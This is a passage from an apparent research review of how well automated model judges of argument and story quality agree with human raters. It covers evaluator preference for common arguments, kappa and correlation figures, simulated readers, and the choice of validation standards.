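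The researchers also tested whether six automated evaluators preferred common arguments. These included models trained on human preferences and a judge that scored the 15 dimensions of the argument taxonomy. All six favored essays with shared arguments over those with unique ones, in 59 to 75 percent of debates, though one result for the human essays could be due to chance. Using such evaluators to train models may therefore reward the models for repeating common arguments.

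No human raters took part in that test, so it doesn't show that readers prefer common arguments. The study also measured diversity without judging whether the unique arguments were good. An argument may be common because it is the strongest available, in which case the evaluators were right to prefer it. Even then, a reader of five essays would learn more if the essays didn't all make the same case.

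### How closely automated judges match people

Automated judges agreed closely with human raters on stories written with and without Llama 3.1's storytelling features, where the difference was obvious. They agreed only weakly to moderately with human raters on Chhun and colleagues' individual stories.

Models' judgments of arguments also match human ratings only modestly. Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 models which of two arguments was better, with a tie as a third option. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, matched the human label on 53 percent of pairs. Always answering "A" would have matched on 46 to 48 percent, depending on the dimension. The paper reports a kappa of 0.49 for the Llama model, but random guessing scored 0.29 by the same calculation. Guessing normally gives a kappa close to zero, so the 0.49 can't be compared with kappas in other studies.

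These results may understate how well models can judge arguments. Each pair had only one crowd worker's label, and nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed. The model's ranking of whole arguments, which combines many comparisons, correlated at about 0.47 with the human ranking. All 12 models have downloadable weights and are well behind today's best models.

Agreement between human and model raters varies greatly by dimension. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a model and a human rater scored chatbot conversations about politics. Their scores correlated at 0.91 for calls to action and 0.88 for named sources and numbers, which a reader can look for directly. The correlation was 0.29 for collaborative framing and 0.11 for hedging. When a chatbot moralized, the model lowered its score for collaborative framing, but the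 human rater usually didn't unless the chatbot was openly hostile.

Automated judges and human readers can also favor different qualities in an argument. Hu had three people rank five unlabeled arguments on each of 30 propositions and explain their choices. They often described the arguments from one method, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own draft, as logically clear but flat, or in one comment "correct but rigid". According to Hu, automated judges put more weight on complete structure, explicit reasoning and dense evidence, while readers also value storytelling, natural prose and the feeling of being persuaded. Both still ranked the ARGUS system first, so they can agree on the best system for different reasons.

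*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends developing measures of individual narrative attributes instead of one benchmark for "narrative quality". Separate measures would also show on which attributes a judge and its human raters disagree.

Some researchers ask a model to play a skeptical reader and report how far an argument moved it. Hu did this as an extra test of ARGUS, which again scored best. But a model's report that it has changed its mind is another rating. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models' judgments with posts from an online forum where people confirm whether a reply changed their view. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.079 to 0.178. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the posters knew their own starting beliefs in far more detail than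 a model could infer from a post, but simulated readers are clearly no substitute for measuring real ones.

### What agreement with raters validates

If an automated judge agrees closely with human raters, researchers can use it in place of similar raters on similar texts. But this agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right, and neither does agreement among human raters. A judge that perfectly reproduced the participants' ratings in the 2026 persuasion experiments would also reproduce their failure to notice false claims.

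A model judge that disagrees with human raters isn't necessarily wrong. The fact-checking model in the 2025 experiments was useful because it could search the web and the participants couldn't, so matching their impressions of accuracy would have made it worse. Hackenburg and colleagues sensibly tested it against professional fact-checkers instead.

The right standard for checking a score depends on what the score is for. Professional fact-checkers are a good standard for accuracy, and the intended readers are the only standard for enjoyment. A judge of effectiveness needs to predict measured changes of mind. People picked the more persuasive message just 58 percent of the time, so testing the judge only against human effectiveness ratings would carry over their errors.
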